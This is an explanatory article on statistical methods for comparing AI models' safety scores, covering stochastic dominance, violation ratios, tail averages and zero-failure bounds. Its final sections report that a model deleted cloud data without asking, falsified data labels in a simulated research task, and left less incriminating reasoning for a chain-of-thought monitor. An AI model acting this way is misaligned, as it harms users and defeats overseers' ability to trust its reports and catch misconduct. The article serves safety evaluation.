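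For matched comparisons, *SafeLLM4SE* recommends the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation, which ranks the differences by size and compares the total ranks in favor of each model. On the three prompts with one run each, one difference is five points in A's favor and the other two are one point each in B's favor. The ranks add up to 3 for each model, so the correlation is 0 (author's calculation). The same six scores therefore favor A when counting pairs, B when counting prompts, and neither model when using this correlation. Anyone reporting that a model "wins" more often needs to state what they counted.

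### Models that beat each other in a circle

With three or more models, the probability of superiority may not produce a ranking. Lumley's *Why there's no such thing as an ordinal test* illustrates this with four dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron. Here the numbers on the dice serve as harm scores for four models, with lower numbers safer (author's calculations).

| | Six equally likely harm scores | Average | Safer in two thirds of pairs than |
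|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.67 | Model 4 |
| Model 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | Model 1 |
| Model 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 3.33 | Model 2 |
| Model 4 | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.00 | Model 3 |

If a developer released these models in order, it could truthfully report each time that the new model was safer than its predecessor in two thirds of pairs. The same claim would be true if it then replaced Model 4 with Model 1.

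Counting by prompt can still produce circles. Suppose lower scores are safer, and on three prompts one model scores 1, 2 and 3, another scores 2, 3 and 1, and a third scores 3, 1 and 2. The first is safer than the second on two prompts, the second is safer than the third on two, and the third is safer than the first on two. All three have the same score distribution, so every unmatched probability is 0.5 (author's calculation).

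Lumley explains that any reasonable comparison that never goes in circles amounts to giving each distribution a single number, such as an average, and comparing those numbers. The probability of superiority doesn't work this way, so no leaderboard with one score per model can match it in every case. Circles can't occur with pass-or-fail scores, where the model with the lower failure rate always comes out ahead. They also can't occur if, in every pair of models, one exceeds each level of harm no more often than the other. It is unclear how often real safety scores form circles, but evaluators who compare several models can check by publishing the result for every pair.

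### The size of the difference doesn't count

If model B had scored 500 on the first prompt instead of 5, A would still be safer in six of nine pairs, because the measure depends only on which response is worse, not on how much worse it is. Lumley argues that when a treatment helps some people and harms others, nobody can judge the trade-off without knowing how large the benefits and harms are. For example, preventive asthma medicine raises the median patient's medical costs but lowers the average cost. Likewise, the probability of superiority can favor a model that gives catastrophic help on a few prompts.

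The measure can also make a modest difference look very large. *SafeLLM4SE* tests its protocol by comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved an average of 93.4% of the problems over 30 runs of the full set, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved an average of 82.4% over 67 runs. Gemini's worst run was better than Qwen's best, so Cliff's delta was 1.0, the highest possible value, even though the averages differed by 11 percentage points. *SafeLLM4SE* reports an interval of 10.3 to 11.6 points for that gap but no interval for Cliff's delta. The formula for fully separated groups would give an interval of 0.77 to 1 (author's calculation).

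Cliff's delta is this high because each score is an average over 164 problems, and averages vary much less than single answers. If each score is instead a single answer marked right or wrong, Cliff's delta is the difference in success rates, about 0.11. By the usual cut-offs, the effect in this experiment is large when the scores are averages and below the threshold for "small" when they are single answers.

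This problem can arise just as easily in a safety evaluation. Suppose two models fail on 3% and 2% of prompts, and each run covers 10,000 independent prompts. Nearly every run of the safer model will have a lower failure rate than every run of the other, so Cliff's delta between runs will be close to 1. Between single responses, it is 0.01 (author's calculation). The scores to compare are those of single responses, because that is what a user receives.

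## Testing whether one model is safer at every level of harm

To compare two models by their average harm, an evaluator has to decide how much worse a severe failure is than a mild one. Sometimes one model is safer under any reasonable choice of weights. Economists call this stochastic dominance and have used it since the late 1960s to compare investments and income distributions. Its two common forms are first-order and second-order dominance.

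### What each order requires

Model A first-order dominates model B if, at every threshold, A exceeds that level of harm no more often than B does, and at some threshold less often:

P(*A* > *x*) ≤ P(*B* > *x*) for every *x*, with < for at least one *x*

Here *A* and *B* are random harm scores from the two models. Lee and Whang (2023), in *PySDTest*, a guide to their software for dominance tests, give two equivalent conditions for dominance. Stated for harm scores, the first is that no quantile of *A* is higher than the same quantile of *B*. The second is that *A*'s average weighted harm is no higher than *B*'s for anyone who gives a more harmful response at least as much weight as a less harmful one. If neither model dominates, two such people can disagree about which one is safer.

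Second-order dominance replaces the share of responses above a threshold with the average amount by which they exceed it:

E[max(*A* − *x*, 0)] ≤ E[max(*B* − *x*, 0)] for every *x*

This is the same as requiring that A's average over its worst 1% of responses is no higher than B's, and likewise for the worst 10%, the worst 50% and every other share. Now only people for whom each further step up the scale adds at least as much harm as the step before have to agree. In finance, these are the risk-averse investors. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but the second is easier to achieve because fewer people have to agree.

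First-order dominance depends only on the order of the severity levels, so renumbering them from 0, 1, 2 to 0, 1, 50 does not affect the result. The same change can affect second-order dominance, which also depends on the spacing between levels.

Here are three invented models, with 1,000 responses each.

| | Severity 0 | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
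| Model A | 900 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.155 |
| Model B | 850 | 120 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Model C | 850 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |

Model C first-order dominates Model B. Both give 150 harmful responses, but 30 of B's are above severity 1 and none of C's are. C doesn't first-order dominate A, because A gives only 100 harmful responses, but C does second-order dominate A. C's worst 100 responses average 1, compared with 1.55 for A's, and C's average is also lower across all 1,000 responses (author's calculation). Someone who thinks every harmful response is equally bad would choose A over C, but anyone who thinks severity matters at least in proportion to the score would choose C.

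### Two models whose curves cross

Neither A nor B dominates the other. For each threshold, the next table gives the number of each model's responses that score above it and the total number of points by which those responses exceed it (author's calculations).

| Threshold | A: at or below | B: at or below | A: above | B: above | A: points above | B: points above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 850 | 100 | 150 | 155 | 182 |
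| 1 | 960 | 970 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 32 |
| 2 | 990 | 998 | 10 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 995 | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A's cumulative curve starts above B's because more of A's responses are harmless, but it is below B's from severity 1 until both reach 1,000. Because the curves cross once, neither model has first-order dominance over the other. The last two columns also rule out second-order dominance in either direction, since A has fewer points than B above 0 but more above every other threshold. When we average severity over the same share of each model's worst responses, B's average is lower for any share up to 12.3%, and A's is lower for any larger share.

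Model A has the lower average severity, and its probability of superiority is 0.52. But it gives ten responses at severity 3 or above, compared with two from model B. Which model is safer therefore depends on how the severity levels are weighted (author's calculations).

| Weights for severities 0 to 4 | A's weighted harm | B's weighted harm | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 150 | A |
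| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 155 | 182 | A |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 180 | 184 | A |
| 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 | 305 | 250 | B |
| 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 5,860 | 600 | B |

In every row but the first, each step up the scale counts at least as much as the one before, so even people who agree that severe failures deserve extra weight can disagree about which of these two models is safer. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because it is about the weights.

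### Tests that assume dominance

The models' true curves may cross even if the curves in a sample don't, and the other way round, so an evaluator needs a statistical test. The most common approach takes dominance as the null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject. Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, developed the standard version, which works for either order. To test whether A first-order dominates B with *N* responses from each, the evaluator takes these steps:

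1. At every threshold, subtract B's share of responses above it from A's share. The test statistic is the largest of these differences times √*N*.
2. Put all the responses in one pool and draw two new samples of *N* from it, with replacement. Calculate the same statistic for them.
3. Repeat the second step thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the statistic is at least as large as the original one.

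Drawing both samples from one pool simulates two equally safe models. Of all the cases in which A's share is never higher than B's, this one is the most likely to produce a large statistic by chance, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate here has a rate of at most 5% in the others. Lee and Whang describe two alternatives to pooling. One draws from each model's own responses and subtracts the gap observed in the original sample. The other multiplies each response's contribution by a random number. For second-order dominance, the test uses the average excess over each threshold instead of the share above it.

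The test can mislead readers when applied to A and B. The largest difference against the hypothesis that B dominates A is 5 percentage points, in the share of harmful responses. The test rejects this hypothesis, with a statistic of 1.58 and a p-value below 0.001. The largest difference against the hypothesis that A dominates B is 1 point, in the share above severity 1. The test doesn't reject this hypothesis, with a statistic of 0.32 and a p-value of about 0.3 (author's calculations, using the large-sample approximation). An evaluator could easily report that the data "are consistent with A dominating B and rule out the reverse". This would be true, but most readers would take it to mean that A is safer at every level of harm, even though A gave five times as many responses at severity 3 or above.

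The test misses the difference in severe failures because it measures every gap in percentage points. Mild failures are common, so their share varies much more from sample to sample, and this variation determines how large any gap must be for the test to detect it. With the same proportions, the test would need about 6,000 responses per model to reject the hypothesis that A dominates B. Comparing only the responses at severity 3 or above, ten from one model and two from the other, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04 with 1,000 responses per model (author's calculations). That p-value is valid only if the evaluator chose the cut-off before seeing the data.

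Failing to reject dominance is therefore weak evidence for it, especially in a small study, where almost no hypothesis is rejected. Researchers still use the approach. For example, *Nonparametric tests for stochastic dominance between linear combinations of risks* (2026) proposes a bootstrap test "in the spirit of" Barrett and Donald and describes it as conservative.

Barrett and Donald's method also assumes that the two samples are independent, which is false when both models answer the same prompts. For that case, Lee and Whang's software includes a method by Linton, Maasoumi and Whang that recalculates the statistic on many smaller subsets of the data. If each subset keeps both models' answers to a prompt together, the method accounts for the dependence between them. It can also test whether any of several models dominates another.

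### Tests that can establish dominance

Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, reverse the hypotheses. Their null hypothesis is that the first model does not dominate the second, so rejecting it leaves dominance as the only possibility.

Suppose B has a successor that fails half as often at every level of severity. At each threshold *x*, the evaluator calculates

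*t*(*x*) = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ SE

where *p*₁ is the share of B's responses above *x*, *p*₂ is the successor's share, and SE is the standard error of their difference, calculated as for any two failure rates. The test statistic is the smallest *t*. If it is above 1.645, the evaluator can claim dominance at the 5% level. There is no need to correct for testing several thresholds, because the successor has to pass at all of them. With 1,000 responses per model, the values are as follows (author's calculations).

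| Threshold | B: responses above | Successor: responses above | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 75 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.58 |

The successor passes the test at thresholds 0 and 1 but not at threshold 2. An evaluator who had decided in advance to test only thresholds 0 and 1 could claim dominance over that range. To include threshold 2, the evaluator would need about 8,100 responses per model, with scores in the same proportions (author's calculation).

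Davidson and Duclos call this restricted dominance and provide a bootstrap test for it. The bootstrap simulates a case where dominance only just fails because the two curves touch at one point. To do this, the evaluator finds the threshold where the evidence for dominance is weakest, which is 1 if the range covers thresholds 0 and 1. The evaluator then reweights the successor's 15 responses above that threshold and B's 30 so that each group makes up 2.25% of its model's total, the average of 1.5% and 3%. Next, the evaluator draws new samples from the reweighted responses, finds the smallest *t* in each, and counts how often it reaches 2.3. In Davidson and Duclos's simulations, this was considerably more reliable than comparing the smallest *t* with 1.645. Davidson's follow-up, also titled *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, extends the method to second-order dominance, where a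 computer has to search for the new weights because no simple formula gives them.

Dominance over a restricted range convinces fewer people than full dominance does. If the range stops at threshold 1, the result holds for anyone who considers a response at severity 3 or 4 no worse than one at severity 2. Davidson and Duclos defend a similar assumption about poverty, arguing that below some income everyone is in such difficulty that their exact income shouldn't affect the assessment. The assumption is much harder to defend for AI safety, because evaluations are often meant to distinguish a serious failure from a catastrophe.

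The two kinds of test can both be inconclusive. Over all three thresholds, the tests reject neither the hypothesis that B's successor dominates B nor the hypothesis that it doesn't. Davidson and Duclos regard the approaches as complementary, because testing the first hypothesis can only show that dominance fails and testing the second can only show that it holds.

### Why the extreme tail resists proof

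On a continuous scale, no amount of data can establish dominance all the way to the worst outcomes. Suppose one of B's *N* responses is more harmful than anything the successor produced. Just below that response's score, B's share is 1/*N* and the successor's is 0, so the formula gives

*t* = √(*N*/(*N* − 1))

which is 1.0005 for 1,000 responses and even closer to 1 for a million. It never gets near 1.645. A larger sample contains a new worst response, and the comparison at that point is again one response against none.

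Severity levels help because many responses can share the top level. If B gave three responses at severity 4 and the successor gave none, *t* would be 1.73, which is above the cut-off of 1.645. But that cut-off relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for such small counts. If both models were equally likely to produce a severity-4 response, all three would still come from B one time in eight. If the successor gave none, B would have to give five for that chance to fall below 5% (author's calculations). If neither model gave a response at severity 4, the data can't show which is more likely to give one.

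Davidson and Duclos suggest that an evaluator can also look for the widest range of harm levels over which the data establish dominance. The end of that range works like the end of a confidence interval and moves outward as the sample grows. It reflects the limits of the evidence, so the evaluator shouldn't treat it as a judgment about which levels of harm matter.

### Almost-dominance

First-order dominance is rare in practice. *Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) examined 510 published comparisons between language-processing models, each based on scores from many training runs, and found first-order dominance in 0.98% of them. A simpler rule, which required one model to have both a higher average and a smaller spread, gave a winner in 49%.

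In 2002, the economists Leshno and Levy proposed a relaxed form of stochastic dominance, based on what "most" decision makers would prefer and excluding those with extreme preferences. This is usually sensible for an investor choosing between funds, but in a safety evaluation, the people excluded may include those who care most about preventing catastrophes.

Del Barrio and colleagues later measured how far a model is from dominance with a violation ratio, which Dror and colleagues brought into machine learning. For harm scores, the ratio for "A dominates B" is

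ε = ∫ max(*Q*ᴬ(*t*) − *Q*ᴮ(*t*), 0)² d*t* ÷ ∫ (*Q*ᴬ(*t*) − *Q*ᴮ(*t*))² d*t*

where *Q*ᴬ(*t*) and *Q*ᴮ(*t*) are the two models' *t*-quantiles and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The top counts only the quantiles at which A is worse. The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A, and the ratios in the two directions add up to 1. To calculate it for the models with crossing curves, sort each one's 1,000 scores from lowest to highest and compare them position by position (author's calculations).

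| Positions | A's score | B's score | Positions × squared gap | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 851 to 900 | 0 | 1 | 50 | A |
| 961 to 970 | 2 | 1 | 10 | B |
| 991 to 995 | 3 | 2 | 5 | B |
| 996 to 998 | 4 | 2 | 12 | B |
| 999 to 1,000 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B |

The scores are equal at all other positions, so the ratio is 29/79, or about 0.37. This means A comes closer to dominating B than B does to dominating A. Without squaring, the ratio would be 23/73. The unsquared ratio is below 0.5 exactly when A has the lower average. Squaring gives large gaps more influence, but not enough here to change which model comes closer to dominating the other.

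Unlike strict first-order dominance, the violation ratio depends on how the severity levels are spaced. Weighting the five levels 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 raises the ratio from 0.37 to 0.98, so that B almost dominates A (author's calculation). An evaluator who reports a violation ratio has therefore decided how bad each level is, possibly without noticing.

To allow for sampling error, the test adds a margin to the ratio:

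ε_min = ε + 1.645 × *σ* × √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*))

Here *n* and *m* are the numbers of scores and *σ* comes from a bootstrap. If ε_min is below a chosen limit, the evaluator declares that A almost dominates B. Dror and colleagues use a limit of 0.5 and report a winner in all 510 comparisons. Under their formula, the margin is positive in both directions, so the two values of ε_min add up to more than 1 (author's calculation). They write that the values add up to exactly 1, which would mean that one model always wins unless both values are 0.5. Because the sum is larger, both values can exceed 0.5, and the test is then inconclusive.

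*deep-significance* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2022) implements the test in software and recommends a stricter limit of 0.2. In its simulations, the test gave no more false positives than standard tests when the two distributions were identical, and fewer as the samples grew, but it missed real differences more often. With enough data, A would pass at a limit of 0.5 and fail at 0.2, so the evaluator should set the limit before seeing the scores. The theory also assumes continuous scores, which a five-level severity scale doesn't produce. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) gives conditions under which bootstrap estimates of the violation ratio are reliable. An evaluator with many tied scores should check the software on similar simulated data before relying on its results.

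### Ranking several models

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, adapted almost-dominance to compare language models and added a second-order version. The second-order version uses the same kind of ratio but replaces each quantile with the total harm in a model's worst share of responses. They recommend it because it accounts for a model's failures, unlike the average win rate that many leaderboards use. In their test of how well 12 models followed instructions, Flan-T5 came sixth by win rate but close to last by the other methods.

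However, the second-order ratio can also favor the model with more severe failures. For A and B it is 0.06, which favors A much more strongly than the first-order ratio of 0.37. The second-order ratio covers every worst share from 0% to 100%. Once the share reaches 15%, it includes every harmful response from both models, and A's total is 27 points lower than B's. That same advantage is then counted again at every larger share. If each model had also answered 9,000 easy prompts without any harm, the second-order ratio would fall to 0.006, while the first-order ratio would still be 0.37 (author's calculations). Easy prompts can therefore make a model with more severe failures look almost dominant. An evaluator who uses the second-order ratio should at least leave out prompts that neither model ever fails.

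With many models, a fixed limit on the ratio may not produce a consistent ranking. Nitsure and colleagues therefore propose a relative test without one. For each model *i*, it averages the violation ratios against the other *k* − 1 models:

ε*ᵢ* = (1/(*k* − 1)) × Σ ε*ᵢⱼ* over all *j* ≠ *i*

The model with the lowest average ranks first. To check whether model *i* really ranks above model *j*, the test looks at the difference ε*ᵢ* − ε*ⱼ*. The claim holds if that difference is below zero by at least

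*z* × *σ*/√*n*

where *n* is the number of scores per model and *σ* again comes from a bootstrap. The value of *z* is 1.645 for a single comparison at the 5% level and higher for several, because the method divides the 5% by the number of pairs. It then combines the pairwise results into one ranking with a Borda count, which awards points for each position. For two models, the relative test is the same as almost-dominance with a limit of 0.5.

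A drawback of the averages is that adding a third model can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose B had a predecessor with 840, 130, 28, 2 and 0 responses at the five severities, almost the same as B but with ten more mild failures. These are the first-order ratios (author's calculations).

| | Against A | Against B | Against B's predecessor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
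| Model B | 0.63 | | 0 | 0.32 |
| B's predecessor | 0.67 | 1 | | 0.84 |

A ranks above B when only the two are compared, but below B when B's predecessor is included. B strictly dominates its predecessor, though it has only a few fewer mild failures, so it gets a perfect 0 for that comparison. A developer could therefore improve a model's rank by adding a slightly worse version of it to the comparison. The ratio for a pair of models is a better guide to which of the two is safer.

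Nitsure and colleagues also used their tests to rank five open models from 2023 by toxicity, though the results are now mainly of historical interest. Each model wrote ten completions for each of about 10,000 toxic prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. A classifier scored each completion for toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity, and the researchers combined the six scores into one. By both orders of dominance, MPT 30B was the least toxic, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. Including the prompt in the scored text moved Falcon up to second place and left the others in the same order. MPT did best on toxic prompts, but Llama 2 7B did best on harmless ones.

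To combine the scores, the researchers replaced each one with its position among all the models' scores. This puts different measures on the same scale but removes information about severity. A response in the worst 1% gets the same position whether it is mildly offensive or a credible threat. The second-order test therefore penalizes low positions without accounting for how severe the harm is.

### Several kinds of harm at once

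Combining scores before a test can also hide which harms occur together. Suppose one model is harmless in half of its sessions and scores 3 for both deception and fraud in the other half. A second model scores 3 for deception alone in half of its sessions and 3 for fraud alone in the other half. Separate tests of deception and fraud would find no difference, even though the first model is harmful in half of its sessions and the second in all of them.

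Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) developed a test for such cases in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*. By their definition, one model dominates another if the two models' responses can be paired so that the first model's response is no more harmful than its partner in any category. In the example, neither model dominates the other.

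If no perfect pairing exists, the test uses the pairing with the lowest overall penalty. A pair adds no penalty in a category where the first model is at least as safe, and a larger penalty the further the first model falls behind. The violation ratio is this lowest penalty divided by the penalty when gaps in both directions count, and it ranges from 0 to 1. With squared gaps, the ratio for the two example models is 0.5, so neither is closer to dominating the other (author's calculation).

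Finding the cheapest pairing takes a lot of data and computing power. With 1,000 responses per model, the computer has to choose a million numbers, one for each possible pair. The error in the cost can also shrink as slowly as *n*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of categories. With six categories, halving the error would then take 64 times as many responses (author's calculation). Rioux and colleagues avoid both problems with entropic regularization, which adds a penalty that pulls the pairing toward a random one:

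cost = (average cost of the pairs) + *λ* × (distance from random pairing)

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A fast method called the Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version, and its error shrinks at the usual rate, so that four times as many responses halve it. The theory also requires a smooth cost, and one of their examples is

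*h*(*z*) = log(1 + e^(*βz*))

where *z* is how far the first model falls behind in a category and *β* controls how closely the curve follows a sharp corner at zero. This cost is never exactly zero, so the ratio stays slightly above 0 even for a model that truly dominates.

Rioux and colleagues prove that the ratio's sampling error is approximately normal in large samples and that a bootstrap estimates it correctly. Unlike the theory for a single score, their proof covers severity levels, because it doesn't require continuous scores and any scale with a top and a bottom satisfies its condition on extreme values. However, it assumes independent responses, and the evaluator still has to choose *λ* and *β*, which affect the ratio.

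### Dominance as a training goal

Dominance has also become a training goal. Safe training usually limits a model's average harm, with a cost model scoring each response. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to improve on a reference version of itself across the quantiles of its harm scores. Their method can also weight some quantiles more than others.

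One variant counted only the worst share of responses in training, and its curve crossed the usual method's. The cost model rated 97% of the variant's responses safe, compared with 93% for the usual method, and the variant's worst responses were less harmful on average. But its average harm across all responses was higher, because the usual method did better on the milder responses, and the variant's training had ignored differences among those. These results come from the same cost model that guided the training. On a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the variant's response in 28.6% of cases and the usual method's in 24.9%, and called the rest ties.

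The training goal is weaker than dominance. It adds up the improvement only at the quantiles where the new model is better, and requires that total to reach a set amount. A model could reach that amount by eliminating mild failures while its severe ones got worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if no quantile gets worse, and say that any worsening usually approaches zero by the end of training.

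### What a dominance verdict leaves out

The violation ratio does not measure how much safer a model is, because dividing by the total gap removes the size of the difference. The ratio is 0 for a new model that differs from its predecessor only by one fewer severity-1 response in a million, and it is also 0 for a model that never fails, because both first-order dominate the predecessor.

The total that Chittepu and colleagues use in training can supply the missing size, because it is in points on the harm scale:

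gap in A's favor = ∫ max(*Q*ᴮ(*t*) − *Q*ᴬ(*t*), 0) d*t*

Swapping A and B gives the gap in B's favor. For the two models with crossing curves, the gaps are 0.050 points in A's favor and 0.023 in B's. Subtracting them gives the difference in averages, 0.027. For B and its successor, the gaps are 0.091 points in the successor's favor and zero in B's (author's calculations). Reporting both gaps shows whether a small difference in averages comes from nearly identical models or from large differences that cancel out.

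Both gaps depend on the spacing of the scale, so a report should also give the share of responses at or above each severity level. The 0.050-point gap in A's favor corresponds to 50 fewer mild failures per 1,000 responses, and the 0.023-point gap in B's favor includes all of A's responses at severity 4.

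## Measuring differences in rare and severe failures

Model A gave ten responses at severity 3 or above and Model B gave two, but A had the lower average severity and came closer to first-order dominance. An evaluator who cares mainly about severe failures can measure them directly with a threshold rate, a high quantile or a tail average.

### Threshold rates, high quantiles and tail averages

The threshold rate is the share of responses at or above a chosen level of harm, P(*H* ≥ *x*), where *H* is a random harm score. A high quantile marks the lower edge of the worst scores, and the tail average is their mean:

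tail average = (1/(1 − *t*)) × ∫ *Q*(*u*) d*u*, from *u* = *t* to 1

Here *Q*(*u*) is the *u*-quantile, and *t* is 0.99 for the worst 1%. With 1,000 responses, the average over the worst 1% is the average of the ten highest scores. Second-order dominance compares these averages for every share of worst responses, not only 1%. These are the results for A and B (author's calculations).

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
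|---|---|---|
| Share at severity 3 or above | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 99% quantile | 2 | 2 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 2.10 | 1.64 |

The quantile does not show the difference because it is the 990th score in order, and the scores above it do not affect it. The threshold rate includes A's ten severe responses but does not distinguish severity 3 from severity 4. If all ten had been at severity 4, the rate would still be 1.0%, while the tail average over the worst 1% would rise from 3.5 to 4. Of the three measures, only the tail average depends on how severe the worst responses are, so it also depends on the spacing of the severity scale.

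Some definitions of the tail average use every score at or above the quantile, which works for continuous scores but not for severity levels. The 99% quantile is 2 for both models, so this version averages 40 of A's responses and 30 of B's. It gives 2.38 for A and 2.07 for B, instead of 3.5 and 2.2 (author's calculation).

Focusing on worse outcomes leaves fewer cases to measure. The relative standard error of a small failure rate is about 1/√*x*, where *x* is the number of failures. A has 100 harmful responses, including ten at severity 3 or above and five at severity 4, so the relative error is 10% for all harmful responses, 32% for severity 3 or above, and 45% for severity 4. The difference between A and B in the tail average over the worst 5% has a standard error of about 0.23 points, ten times that of the difference in ordinary averages. But the difference itself is 17 times as large,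 so in this example the tail average separates A from B more clearly (author's calculations).

OpenAI used a threshold rate to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks recreated from its employees' work. An AI monitor rated the severity of each model's behavior from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra at severity 3 or above on 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol on 73 (0.135%). It flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%. Sol's rate was 1.4 times Astra's for milder problems and 2.1 times Astra's for severe ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 3.2 (author's calculations).

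However, the monitor judged misbehavior by reading the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and OpenAI also found that Astra's is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught every severe case from Sol but only 47% of Astra's, the two models' true rates of severe cases would be equal (author's calculation).

### Do models with similar averages differ in the tail?

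Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with one response per prompt. Three judge models scored each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the four scores, *h*₁ to *h*₄, into a "log-risk":

*L* = −Σ log(1 − *h*ᵢ)

They then averaged *L* over each model's worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts. The published results don't support a claim as strong as the abstract's, that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. The two pairs of models below have similar averages, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

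| Model | Average log-risk | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.52) | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 (0.40 to 0.52) | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 (1.11 to 1.31) | 5.29 (4.95 to 5.61) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 (1.19 to 1.41) | 5.73 (5.11 to 6.49) |

Of the 11 models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places when ranked by the tail instead of the overall average, and their intervals overlap. In the other pair, gpt-oss-120b does better on both measures, although Abhishek and colleagues present the pair as a case where the tail changes the decision. The interval for that pair's tail difference, −0.23 to 1.25, also includes zero. Models whose tails did differ twofold also had very different overall averages. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tail average was 1.69, less than half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, and its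 overall average was only a third of Gemini's.

The study provides evidence that 901 prompts are enough to compare the tails of models' safety score distributions. The researchers resampled the prompts, keeping all models' answers to each prompt together. For 44 of the 55 pairs of models, the interval for the tail difference excluded zero. They recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them individually.

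The size of the gaps between models depends heavily on the logarithm. When Abhishek and colleagues calculated the tail average on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.962 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.998. In log-risk, they score 3.50 and 8.40. The logarithm turns a harm score of 0.9 into 2.3, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9 (author's calculation), so a tail average can depend on whether a judge gives a response 0.99 or 0.999.

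A second study, *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), reports harm quantiles beside the usual failure rate. It proves that a limit on average harm still allows a substantial share of large failures. On a scale from 0 to 4, for example, an average of 0.1 allows up to 2.5% of responses to have severity 4 (author's calculation). Entesari and Fazlyab therefore trained models under a limit on the share of safety examples that get worse by more than a set amount. To test this method, they fine-tuned three open models on ordinary tasks, using training data that was half harmful. A classifier then estimated the probability that each model's response to each of 700 harmful prompts was harmful. The results below are for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, fine-tuned on sentiment classification.

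| Stage | Share above 0.4 | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| After extra safety training | 35.0% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Then harmful data, no defense | 54.6% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Then harmful data, with the new limit | 34.0% | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The extra safety training cut the usual rate by eight points, but the high quantiles rose slightly. At the 90% quantile, the rise is about one standard error (author's rough calculation from the published figures), so it could easily be noise. The training seems to have removed many borderline responses without measurably improving the worst ones, which the rate alone would not show.

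The quantiles also qualify the paper's main claim that its method leaves the earlier model's safety essentially intact. For the larger Qwen-3.5-9B, the rate hardly changed, going from 54.6% to between 53.6% and 54.8% depending on the task, but the 90% quantile rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86. A higher classifier probability doesn't necessarily mean worse harm, however. For Llama 3.1 8B, Entesari and Fazlyab reported the median in their main results because the higher quantiles were close to 1 for every method.

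### What zero failures can show

If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, it has no failures at all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials and warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless just because nobody was harmed. The bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 3.7/*n*, and a single failure raises the one-sided bound to about 4.7/*n* (author's calculations).

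Apollo Research also did 20,000 control runs of the simulated research task in which Astra had falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The control prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified no labels, according to OpenAI. The upper bound on the rate is 3/20,000, or 0.015%. The original rate of 0.17% would have produced about 34 falsifications, so the explanation clearly made a difference. But a rate of 0.015% would still mean 150 falsifications in a million runs (author's calculations), and the bound applies only to this task with this prompt. Because OpenAI gives no control result for Sol, the result can't show which model is safer under those conditions.

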